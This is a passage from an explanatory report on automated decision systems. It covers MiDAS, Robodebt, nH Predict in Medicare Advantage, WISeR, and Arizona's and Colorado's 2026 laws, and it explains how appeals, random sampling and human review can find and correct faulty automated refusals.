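Michigan had a similar failure with MiDAS, an automated system for unemployment claims that flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. A state review of some of these cases found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). If the reviewed cases were typical, almost 50,000 of the findings would have been false. Separately, OPEN MINDS's *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found only 8 per cent of appeals ended with fraud confirmed. The auditor also found that in 2014 the state had not properly notified people of the accusations, so many could not appeal in time.

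Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggest that one cause was a fault in importing data, which often left the system without information it needed to judge fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes this fault and reports that nobody actively supervised the system for almost two years. Some of those accused had to pay the money back. In 2017 the state agreed to sweeping reforms, and it later awarded a US$78 million contract to replace MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan. Correcting one person's record did not fix the cause, as with the landlord's ledger in Doyle's case.

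### Searching for the same fault

In both places, an appeal should have triggered a search for other people with the same problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) records the Royal Commission's finding that neither Australian department had a system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions or bringing important ones to senior officials. The departments therefore learned nothing from successful appeals about the people who had not appealed.

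If Nolan had won, the first step would have been to record the fault in words that a colleague could search for. "The only evidence of fortnightly earnings was an annual total" describes a whole class of debts that a database search can find, while "Debt set aside" doesn't identify the fault.

Someone then has to decide how far the fault extends. If Nolan's employer had typed A$26,000 instead of A$2,600, the department could correct her record and check the café's other workers. But averaging was a fault in the method, so every debt that relied on it needed review. That review should include people who have already paid or clicked "agree", and the department should correct their cases without waiting for them to apply.

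Bundy's point about the 13,000 decisions is a fair objection to having senior staff read everything, but they don't need to. If a department loses 3,000 appeals a year and the employee who handles each one spends two minutes recording the fault, the recording takes 100 hours a year. Managers can then read a few rulings from any category of fault that keeps growing.

The categories used to record appeal outcomes can hide faults in the original decisions. If Nolan wins by producing an old payslip, the department might record "new evidence from customer", which implies that its decision was sound. If 200 people win this way, the fault is probably that the department never asked their employers. Settlements can also hide faults, because a department that cancels each disputed debt just before the hearing may never lose a case. The Ombudsman therefore recommends that senior executives receive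 quarterly figures on settlements and withdrawals as well as overturned decisions. The share of appeals that succeed still needs careful interpretation, as Medicare Advantage shows.

A stronger objection is that one ruling may be mistaken. The tribunal accepted averaging in 114 cases, and a department that rewrote its rules after every defeat would treat people inconsistently. The department may disagree with a ruling, but it should then appeal and stop collecting similar debts until the appeal is decided. This goes further than the Royal Commission, which recommended that the agency stop recovering a debt while that debt is in dispute, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue. The extra delay would cost the government little if the debts turned out to be real. But someone losing A$60 a fortnight to a false debt would be A$480 short after 16 weeks, the tribunal's median time for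 Services Australia cases in 2023–24.

With a machine-learning model, the search is harder because an appeal may show that a flag was wrong without showing why. The department could start with cases that share the same data source or main factors, and have staff check a random sample of them. If 40 of 200 similar flags turn out to be wrong, compared with 10 of 200 other flags, the department has good reason to suspend that group of flags before it finds the cause.

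The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended systems for bringing significant rulings to the attention of senior officials, and easier public access to important first-instance decisions. It also recommended independent scrutiny of the rules and algorithms in automated systems, and better ways for front-line staff to report problems. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, fully or in principle, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In October 2024 a new tribunal replaced the old one, with added powers to refer and escalate cases.

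Departments have been slower to change how they respond when they lose at the tribunal. In 2024 the Ombudsman examined four agencies, including Services Australia, and none had published an agency-wide strategy for learning from tribunal decisions. That October, the Department of Social Services announced that it would review debts affected by income apportionment, a different way of spreading earnings across benefit periods. It planned to apply its own reading of the law, which a tribunal ruling had cast doubt on two months earlier. In March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation of automated government decisions (*NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

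## Medicare Advantage and nH Predict: what appeal figures show

In 2024, insurers in the American programme Medicare Advantage fully or partly reversed about four in five of the denials that patients appealed. But patients appealed only about one denial in nine, so it is hard to know what those reversals imply about the rest. Robodebt raised a different problem, because officials ignored appeals that people had won.

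Medicare is public health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide this cover for a fixed payment per member, so they keep more money when members use less care. They often require prior authorization, which is the insurer's approval before treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, 95 per cent of members are in plans that require it for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, such a stay cost an average of $16,000 in 2023.

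### How nH Predict estimates a stay

The software nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which manages this care for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the owner of the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Casey Ross and Bob Herman described the software in a 2023 series for the health news site STAT, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The software finds similar people in a database of six million patients and produces an expected length of stay and a target discharge date.

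Suppose ten similar patients need 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 20, 24 and 32 days of care, an average of 17. If an insurer stopped paying for each patient's care after day 17, four patients would go without a total of 26 days of care they needed. The patient who needed 32 days would miss 15 of them, even though the estimate was exactly right on average.

The lengths of stay in the database may also reflect more than medical need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who researches bias in algorithms, told STAT that the length of a stay depends partly on whether the patient has family at home and can afford to remain. Some patients in the database presumably left early because their money ran out, and the software would treat their stays as normal recoveries. NaviHealth has not published any study of how accurate its predictions are.

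The case manager gathers the records and either asks for more time or recommends ending payment. One of naviHealth's physicians then decides; the software does not issue denials. The company says it uses nH Predict only as a guide to the help a patient may need, and that its physicians apply Medicare's coverage rules.

Frances Walter's case shows why patients' lawyers doubt this. The software estimated that Walter, who was 85 and had a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of treatment. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress or use the toilet without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate in concluding that she no longer qualified. More than a year later, a judge called the denial "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

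The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told STAT that insurers may use software to predict how long a patient will stay but may not end care based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

### The targets for case managers

According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3 per cent of the days nH Predict projected. In 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1 per cent. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the software projected a total of 100 days for ten people, their combined stays were meant to be less than 101 days.

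Unlike a limit on each patient, a group target lets short stays make up for long ones, but one case manager has too few patients for this to work reliably. If she had 30 patients whose needs varied as much as those of the ten above, chance alone would put her over the 1 per cent margin more than four times in ten, even if the software were right on average. She could bring the figure down only by ending somebody's stay earlier.

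Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said naviHealth fired her for missing paperwork deadlines and goals, including this one. She and other former employees said managers turned down most requests for more time. In 2021, staff complained that one physician kept overruling their recommendations to continue care, and a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

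UnitedHealth said naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or reward employees for doing so. A spokesperson said the 1 per cent figure came from company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. Another manager said naviHealth was unaware of complaints about physicians not reading the files. The documents are good evidence that the target existed. Its effect on physicians' decisions is still disputed, and the evidence for that effect comes mainly from a few former employees.

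### What the Senate investigation found

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents obtained from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, denied 1.4 per cent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6 per cent in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests for it. Its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 per cent. Regulators collected only the overall rate, so they could not have seen the rise in denials for skilled nursing facilities.

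The timing alone does not show that nH Predict caused the increase. UnitedHealthcare was also testing other software in those years, and clinicians who used one of those systems in tests denied more requests. According to the company's minutes, this was because of evidence that the first reviewers had missed. A 2022 presentation described a case manager using nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay, but UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm never decided admissions and that the presentation was wrong if it implied otherwise.

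The subcommittee cited STAT's reporting on staff targets and produced no evidence of its own about them, so its investigation does not independently confirm that reporting.

### The case against UnitedHealth

The estate of Gene Lokken and other patients or their families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota in 2023. They allege that the companies used artificial intelligence "in place of real medical professionals" (quoted in *AI-Generated Denials*, Columbia Law Review). The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. Those two are based on a promise in the insurer's policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

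In March 2026 a second judge, who handles the exchange of evidence, decided what UnitedHealth must hand over. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace physicians' judgement, and what savings it expected from naviHealth. It also requires records, going back to November 2017, of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations. Those records could settle the argument about targets. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code.

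UnitedHealth objected that one of the requests rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The judge left that question for later, so the order is not a finding against the company. In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the timetable for evidence and for deciding whether the case can go ahead as a class action. By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) calls this the filed-rate defence, which generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would alter a regulator-approved price.

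### Appeals that outlast the stay

Medicare has five levels of appeal. The first two depend on whether the insurer refused to approve the patient's admission to a facility or stopped paying partway through a stay.

| | Insurer stops paying for a stay | Insurer refuses admission |
|---|---|---|
| First appeal | An outside reviewer decides, normally by the end of the day after it has the records | The insurer reconsiders, within 72 hours if the case is urgent and 30 days if not |
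| Second appeal | The outside reviewer looks again, within 14 days | An outside reviewer decides, within the same limits as the insurer |
| Later appeals | A judge, then the Medicare Appeals Council, then a federal court | The same |

The process in the first column looks fast, but the patient must also act quickly. The insurer must give notice at least two days before payment ends, and the patient must normally appeal by noon on the day before it ends. If a notice arrives at four o'clock on a Friday and payment ends on Sunday, she has until noon on Saturday to understand it, reach her doctor and call the reviewer. If she stays and loses the appeal, she may have to pay for the extra days.

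Dolores Millam also got her notice at four o'clock on a Friday. She had broken her leg and entered a Wisconsin nursing home on 3 August 2020 with orders to keep her weight off the leg for at least six weeks. The software had estimated a 15-day stay. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying shortly after the 15 days ended, while staff were still using a hoist to move her. She lost her first two appeals, stayed anyway and went home in late October with a bill of almost $40,000. On 25 November a judge ruled that the insurer should pay for all her treatment, but a patient who could not risk the $40,000 would have had to leave in August.

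Winning quickly may not be enough either. Gloria Bent told STAT that she won two appeals in July 2022 for her husband Gary, who was recovering from brain surgery. Each win gave him only a few days before the next denial, and she lost the third appeal. He went home with a fever and returned to hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis, though nobody has shown that the early discharge caused his illness.

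In July 2026, two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients receive another notice after winning an appeal, and how soon. To avoid repeated notices, an insurer could require a physician to record what has changed since the last appeal before it sends another notice.

The naviHealth employee who first rang Bent gave her a discharge date but did not mention an algorithm or explain how the company had reached the date. With the ten invented patients above, a case manager could say:

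"Our software estimated 17 days, which is the average for patients like your husband. Four in ten of them need longer. Dr Shah read yesterday's therapy notes and thinks he can manage at home, because he can now climb the stairs with a rail. If you disagree, you can ring this number before noon tomorrow. You don't need to send any documents first."

### What 80 successful appeals prove

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, and patients appeal 100 of the denials and win 80 times. The appeals don't show that 80 per cent of all the denials were wrong, as a newspaper might report, or that only 8 per cent were, as the insurer might answer.

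| | Denials | Fewest that could be wrong | Most that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed and overturned | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Appealed and upheld | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Never appealed | 900 | 0 | **900** |
| **Total** | 1,000 | **80** | **980** |

The 900 denials nobody appealed probably differ from the 100 that somebody did, although the newspaper assumes they are alike. A doctor is more likely to help with an appeal when the case is strong, which would mean the other 900 denials were correct more often. But some patients don't appeal because they are too ill or have nobody to make the calls, and their cases may be just as strong. The insurer's assumption that everyone who didn't appeal accepted a correct decision is no better supported than the newspaper's.

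Even the 80 should be interpreted with caution, because the table treats every appeal ruling as correct. A reviewer may also have denied a request because the hospital forgot to attach a scan, with the insurer approving it once the scan arrived. The patient was entitled to the care, but the reviewer made no mistake on the evidence available. If many reversals are like this, the insurer should fix its request form before retraining its reviewers.

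To find out how many of the 900 denials were wrong, the insurer has to review some of them. It could draw 100 at random and have physicians who had no part in the denials review the full medical records. If they found 15 wrong denials, that would suggest about 135 errors among the 900 and, with the 80 already known, about 215 in total. Another sample would give a slightly different answer, so the plausible range for the total is roughly 160 to 290. A sample of 400 with the same share of errors would narrow that range to roughly 190 to 240.

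Even the smaller sample is far more informative than "80 to 980", and reviewing it would take one physician about two and a half weeks at an hour per file. The files must be chosen at random, because a manager could pick easy ones. The insurer should also approve the care in the 15 cases it now knows it wrongly denied. If it reviews the sample within days of the denials, some of those patients will still be able to use the care.

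### The actual figures

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers nationally denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 per cent, in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of those, or about 380,000. About 3.6 million denials were never appealed. On these figures alone, between 380,000 and about 4 million denials could have been wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were.

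The US health department's inspector general reviewed a random sample of denials from an earlier year. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, physicians checked the medical records behind 250 prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest insurers. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* reports that 13 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

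The sample covered all denials, appealed or not, so the 13 per cent figure estimates the share of all denials that were wrong, which the overturn rate can't do. If the same share held in 2024, insurers wrongly denied about 530,000 requests that year. That is more than the number overturned, but far below the 3.3 million you would get by applying the 80.7 per cent overturn rate to every denial. The estimate is rough because the sample was small and five years older than the KFF figures.

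The concern is greater for skilled nursing facilities. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers requests for admission that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. The insurers denied 12 per cent of these requests. Patients and providers appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95 per cent of the denials that were appealed. Out of every 100 denials, about 17 were overturned and 82 went unchallenged. These insurers had about 86 per cent of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95 Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

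NaviHealth handled half of these requests and denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent where insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers overturned 97 per cent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed, and the two senators report that UnitedHealthcare overturned 99.7 per cent of those for its own members. It is hard to believe that the first review was working when almost every appeal succeeded. The inspector general asked CMS to find out what was going wrong at that stage, and CMS neither agreed nor disagreed.

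The figures concern admission to a facility, while the lawsuit is about payment ending after patients are admitted, so they don't measure nH Predict's estimates. UnitedHealthcare also denied 66 per cent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, compared with an average of 41 per cent at 16 smaller insurers, but naviHealth has stated in the Minnesota case that it does not use nH Predict for such hospitals. If that is true, the software can't explain the gap.

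### Why a low overturn rate may not be good news

The share of appealed denials that an insurer overturns is a poor basis for ranking insurers. In 2024 Centene overturned 95.5 per cent of appealed denials and Kaiser 51.0 per cent, but patients appealed only 1.6 per cent of Kaiser's denials. The rate also varies by type of care. The American Hospital Association reports that insurers overturned 43 per cent of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 per cent for long-term hospitals. The insurer itself hears the first appeal against a refused admission, so these lower rates may mean either that more of the denials were correct or that insurers were less willing to reverse them.

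An insurer can also lower its overturn rate without making better decisions. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Suppose software could predict both perfectly for the 1,000 denials above. The insurer could approve the 80 requests that would have won on appeal, leaving 920 denials, 20 appeals and an overturn rate of zero. The 900 patients who did not appeal would still have their denials unreviewed.

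The 80 patients would be better off because they would get their care at once. The same prediction could help the insurer find weak denials and correct the reasons behind them. The subcommittee's account doesn't establish which use the group had in mind. In either case, people could no longer use the overturn rate to detect problems among the other 900 and would need to check a random sample.

### WISeR: prior authorization in traditional Medicare

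Traditional Medicare has required prior authorization for only a few services. On 1 January 2026 CMS extended the requirement to more services in six states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington) through a trial called WISeR, which uses artificial intelligence and similar technology to review requests. The trial covers services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or waste, including skin substitutes for severe wounds, electrical nerve stimulators and some treatments for joint and back pain.

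CMS has a reason to try this, because an earlier prior authorization programme for non-emergency ambulance journeys saved about $650 million over four years. CMS extended that programme nationwide after it met the conditions on access and quality.

The method of payment is more worrying, because the technology companies that review WISeR requests receive a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. A refused treatment that the patient needed counts as prevented spending unless somebody overturns the refusal, just as false debts counted as savings under Robodebt. Software may support an approval without a person's involvement, but a licensed clinician must make the decision to refuse. That clinician is therefore the main protection against a bad refusal, but works for a company that earns more when it refuses treatment.

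Appeals are unlikely to correct for this. In 2022, the last year for which KFF gives comparable figures, people appealed only 6.4 per cent of prior authorization denials in traditional Medicare, and 28.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded. CMS could instead have independent physicians review a random sample of each company's refusals every month, and reduce the company's payment based on the share they find wrong. The savings would then be more informative, because a company could not profit from refusals the physicians found wrong.

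### Arizona's requirement for individual review

Some states have responded to automated denials by requiring a clinician to review each one. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review a claim or prior authorization request before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source, including software.

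The law makes a named physician responsible for each denial. It also covers a director who signs whatever the software recommends, but that part is harder to enforce. UnitedHealth already says that medical directors make every adverse decision, and an Arizona insurer could say the same of a director who spends a minute on each file. To tell whether the director's judgement was independent, a regulator would need the kind of records that the Minnesota court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce, on staff targets as well as individual decisions.

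The law is also unlikely to help an Arizonan in Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans. She would have to rely on the CMS rule that a plan cannot end her care based on a prediction alone, and on an appeal, which she may have less than a day to file.

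## Colorado's 2026 law: designing an appeal route from notice to remedy

Arizona's law requires a doctor's judgement before an insurer refuses care. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, instead lets organisations use software in decisions about homes, jobs, loans and several other services. They must explain a bad result afterwards and, within limits, have a person reconsider it. The Act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

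The Act leaves much of the appeal's design to the organisation. For example, a landlord could comply with the Act and still not tell a rejected applicant about her rights until a month after someone else has moved in.

### What Colorado dropped from its 2024 law

The new Act replaces a law that Colorado passed in May 2024 to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, which never took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* (2026) lists the provisions removed, including a duty of reasonable care and compulsory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Businesses had criticised the breadth of those requirements, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* (2026). The governor's working group then drafted a replacement that relied on notices, explanations, human review and records, according to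 Boudjalis's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*.

The change saves companies a lot of paperwork, but it also removes their general duty to look for unfair patterns before anyone complains. State discrimination law still applies, and a court can divide fault between the company that made the software and the one that used it. But organisations will now learn about many problems only from appeals, if at all.

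### Which decisions the Act covers

The Act covers education, employment, renting or buying a home, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. An adverse outcome can be a refusal, a termination or much worse terms, such as a deposit so large that the tenant cannot rent the flat.

The Act has wide exceptions. Most health insurers and hospitals are exempt because federal health privacy law covers them, so the Act would not apply to a tool like nH Predict. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office thinks the Act does not bind state and local governments, which would exclude a state-run version of Robodebt. The Act covers work only if it creates or may create an employment relationship, so a self-employed Uber driver would probably have no rights under it.

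The software must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Clerical uses don't count. An October draft of the attorney general's rules presumed material influence whenever the decision-maker saw a score and the decision matched it, though the organisation could try to rebut this, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). Under the adopted rules, software may materially influence a decision if the decision-maker reviews its output, or if the organisation uses it to narrow what that person considers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026).

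Businesses objected to the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for a narrower version that followed the Act's wording. Others argued at a public hearing that a person can independently reach the same result as the software. This can happen by chance. Suppose a manager ignores the software and refuses 30 of every 100 applicants, and the software also marks 30 for refusal. Even if their decisions are unrelated, about nine of her refusals will match the software's.

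If the presumption is mistaken, the organisation has to provide an explanation and perhaps a review. Without the presumption, an applicant would have to prove what the manager was thinking. A manager who wants to show that she decided independently can record her decision before she opens the score.

This test gives people rights they would lack under the EU's Article 22 or Britain's safeguards, which apply only to solely automated decisions. In Colorado, Doyle could have asked for a review even if Mark at the letting agency had read her bank statements, as long as the score had influenced him.

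### The rules and the lawsuit

The attorney general's department adopted its rules on 19 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The attorney general must issue a formal opinion before the rules can be published, and they become final 20 days after publication.

A lawsuit by the AI company xAI may delay enforcement of the Act. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that a federal court gave xAI 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until 17 December, to ask the court to block the Act. The attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The court's order does not change the Act's starting date, so an organisation that waits for the ruling could have to explain decisions without a procedure for doing so.

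### One refusal, step by step

In an invented case, Renee Tafoya, a school bus driver, applies for a flat in Pueblo at $1,450 a month. The landlord, a company with 400 flats, uses software from Larkfield Screening. The software scores her 48 out of 100, below the landlord's cut-off of 60. Colin Beck, who handles applications, sees the score and refuses her.

| Date in 2027 | What the Act requires | What the landlord adds |
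|---|---|---|
| 11 January: Tafoya applies | A clear notice that software will influence the decision | A sentence on the form about what the software looks at |
| 14 January: Beck refuses her | A plain-language account within 30 days, by 13 February | The account goes out the same morning, with the records attached |
| 15 January: she objects | On request, instructions for correcting data and a chance of human review | One phone number and email address for both |
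| 15 to 22 January: she waits | Nothing about keeping the flat free | The landlord holds the flat |
| 19 January: review | A trained reviewer with authority, if this is commercially reasonable | A reviewer who had no part in the refusal, and a deadline |
| 20 January: result | No written reasons for the result | An answer to each of her points |
| 25 January: follow-up | No search for similar cases | A search for others with the same fault |

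The landlord can give the first notice through a prominent link near the application form. Applicants would probably skip a link that mentions only "automated tools". If the form says the software searches court records by name, an applicant who shares a name with someone else can warn the landlord before the decision.

After refusing Tafoya, the landlord must describe the decision and the software's part in it, explain her rights and tell her how to get more information. That information includes the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The Act itself does not expressly require the landlord to say why it refused her.

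The draft rules went further. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required the principal reasons and ruled out a bare reference to "internal standards or policies". If a score was one of those reasons, the organisation had to disclose it and identify the data behind it. One example was a tenant whose deposit doubled because a model put her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. The October draft kept these requirements and added that a notice must say what was missing if the application was incomplete. Whatever the final wording requires, a landlord that already has this information can include it:

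"We have refused your application for 22 Alder Street. Colin Beck made the decision this morning, after software from Larkfield Screening (version 4.2) scored you 48 out of 100. We normally accept a score of 60 or more. The two main reasons were an eviction case in Pueblo County from March 2022 and your credit score of 590. Both records are attached. The software can match a court case to the wrong person. You can tell us if anything is wrong or if we should consider something else. You don't need to prove it first. If you reply by 5 p.m. tomorrow, we will keep the flat free until 22 January while Grace Kim reviews your application. She had no part in today's decision and can approve it. You can ask for a review until 15 March, but we may have let this flat by then."

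### Giving her the evidence as well as the reason

Tafoya has never been evicted. If the email had mentioned an eviction but left out the court record, she could only have denied it. The record includes a case number and another woman's date of birth, which she can use to argue that the eviction wasn't hers.

In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment filed in the Colorado rulemaking, University of North Texas master's student Kerry Thornhill argues that people affected by a decision must be able to identify its grounds and investigate what may be wrong. The August draft accepted "credit score and length of employment" as a specific enough reason, but by Thornhill's standard it is only a start, because an applicant can't tell from it whether the landlord recorded her employment as six years or six months.

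Tafoya could get the details from the landlord under the Act, but she might have to ask first about the software, then for her personal data, then for a correction, and finally for a review. If each answer took a week, she would spend most of a month getting information the landlord could have sent with its first email. Organisations should therefore send the records with the refusal unless they contain another person's data or a genuine trade secret. The Act lets an organisation withhold trade secrets but requires it to tell the person when it does.

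### An error and a second chance

Tafoya replies that the landlord made an error because the eviction is not hers. She also accepts that her credit score is correct, but asks for a better outcome because she has paid her rent on time for two years, a fact the software did not use.

An appeal form should allow both. If its only options are "incorrect data" and "no error", Tafoya has nowhere to send her rent receipts. The Act's correction right would not help her, because it applies to facts and does not require an organisation to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The right to human review and reconsideration has no such restriction, so she can rely on that instead.

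The two claims also call for different follow-up, so the landlord should record their results separately. A false eviction record may affect other tenants, so the landlord should look for any who were affected. If Kim decides that two years of receipts outweigh a low credit score, that decision does not show a fault in the software.

Tafoya needs much less evidence to open a review than to reverse the decision. Her statement that she has never been evicted, with her date of birth, should be enough for Kim to open one. To remove the record, Kim needs to confirm that it belongs to someone else. If the landlord asked for a certified court document before starting a review, Tafoya might lose the flat while she waited for it. Recipients were in a similar position under Robodebt when they were asked for payslips that were years old.

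The difference reflects the harm each mistake does. An unnecessary review takes Kim perhaps 45 minutes, while refusing to open a justified one deprives Tafoya of a home. An unjustified reversal is more serious for the landlord, which could end up with a tenant who does not pay, so it is reasonable to ask for better evidence at that stage. Kim can often get this evidence herself, since she can open the court's file in a few minutes and already has access to the landlord's records.

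### The review and the result

The Act defines meaningful human review more fully than most of the laws in earlier sections. The reviewer must be trained, must have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer needs enough information to understand the software's purpose and limits, the categories of data it used and the main factors behind the result, and must also consider any relevant primary evidence available.

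The requirement for primary evidence is the most useful one here. Larkfield's report summarizes court records, and anyone who reads only the summary will probably agree with Beck. Kim opens the court's own file and sees that the tenant in the eviction case is a different Renee Tafoya, who is nine years older. Kim asks Larkfield to recalculate the score without the case, and the score rises to 57.

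That is still below the cut-off. If the landlord had treated the appeal purely as a data correction, it would have fixed the record and refused Tafoya again. Kim reads the rent receipts, checks two of the payments with the current landlord and approves the application. She writes:

"The eviction case belongs to someone with a different date of birth. I have removed it from your file and asked Larkfield to correct its records. Your score is now 57, which is still below 60. I have approved your application because you have paid your rent on time for 24 months. The software did not have that information. The flat is yours if you sign by Friday."

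If Kim had refused Tafoya again, Kim should still have answered both points in the letter. "We have reviewed your case and our decision stands" would not show whether anybody had opened the court file. The correction at Larkfield also matters because Tafoya may apply to another landlord that uses the same report. She can also dispute the record directly with Larkfield under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers tenant screening as well as credit reports.

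The Act does not expressly require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the first decision. Beck might meet the definition, but he would be reviewing his own decision. The October draft allowed reviewers from inside or outside the organisation. A landlord with one member of staff could pay an outside reviewer or exchange reviews with another small landlord. The landlord should not ask Larkfield to do the review, because Larkfield has a reason to defend its own score.

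A landlord can refuse a review that is not "commercially reasonable". The adopted rules list factors for judging this, including the possible harm to the person, the cost of the review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. An organisation that refuses on this ground must support its decision with specific evidence. The staffing factor could reward bad preparation, because a company that never trains a reviewer can say it has none. Regulators should give little weight to a shortage the company could have avoided.

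### Holding the flat

An appeal does little for Tafoya if the landlord lets the flat to someone else while Kim is reading her file. The October draft required organisations to pause an adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected the data. This works well for a decision to end something a person already has, because a landlord can leave a tenant in her flat for another fortnight and a lender can leave an account open. But pausing a refusal doesn't help an applicant unless the landlord also keeps the flat empty.

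Keeping a flat empty costs money and may leave another applicant waiting, so the landlord in this case holds it for at most eight days, and only if the applicant replies by the end of the day after the refusal. That deadline is very short for someone who works shifts or needs an interpreter, so a later appeal can still succeed. If it does, the landlord offers the next similar flat at the same rent, without a new application fee.

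### Finding the next Renee Tafoya

Kim has noted that the software matched a court case by name and county without comparing dates of birth. Her manager, Luis Ortega, has the authority to stop using part of the software. On 25 January he tells staff to ignore the software's court records until Larkfield fixes the fault. He also has them search the past year's refusals. They find 26 that mention an eviction, and in five of these the date of birth does not match. The landlord writes to all five applicants, although it refused four of them before the Act applied.

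Other landlords may be making the same mistake, and Ortega can't see their files. But the Act requires developers to tell the organisations that use their software about its known limitations. Once Ortega has reported the fault in writing, Larkfield will find it difficult to claim it didn't know. Organisations should routinely report such faults to the supplier, even though the Act does not require it.

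The landlord can search old refusals only if it has kept the right records. It must keep records reasonably necessary to show its compliance with the Act, and must keep them for at least three years, in this case until 14 January 2030. The Act's examples are version numbers, change logs and documents about changes made to reduce risks. Kim's notes, the court file and the reason for the reversal are more useful for finding other tenants, and would also show that she considered primary evidence.

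### If the landlord ignores her

If the landlord never replies, Tafoya can complain to the attorney general, but the Act gives her no new right to sue. She could still use existing laws, for example if she believes the landlord discriminated against her.

The attorney general must normally give the landlord 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before taking action. If he sent a notice on 15 March, the landlord would have until 14 May, four months after refusing her. He can skip this step if the violation was knowing or repeated, and the whole provision expires on 1 January 2030.

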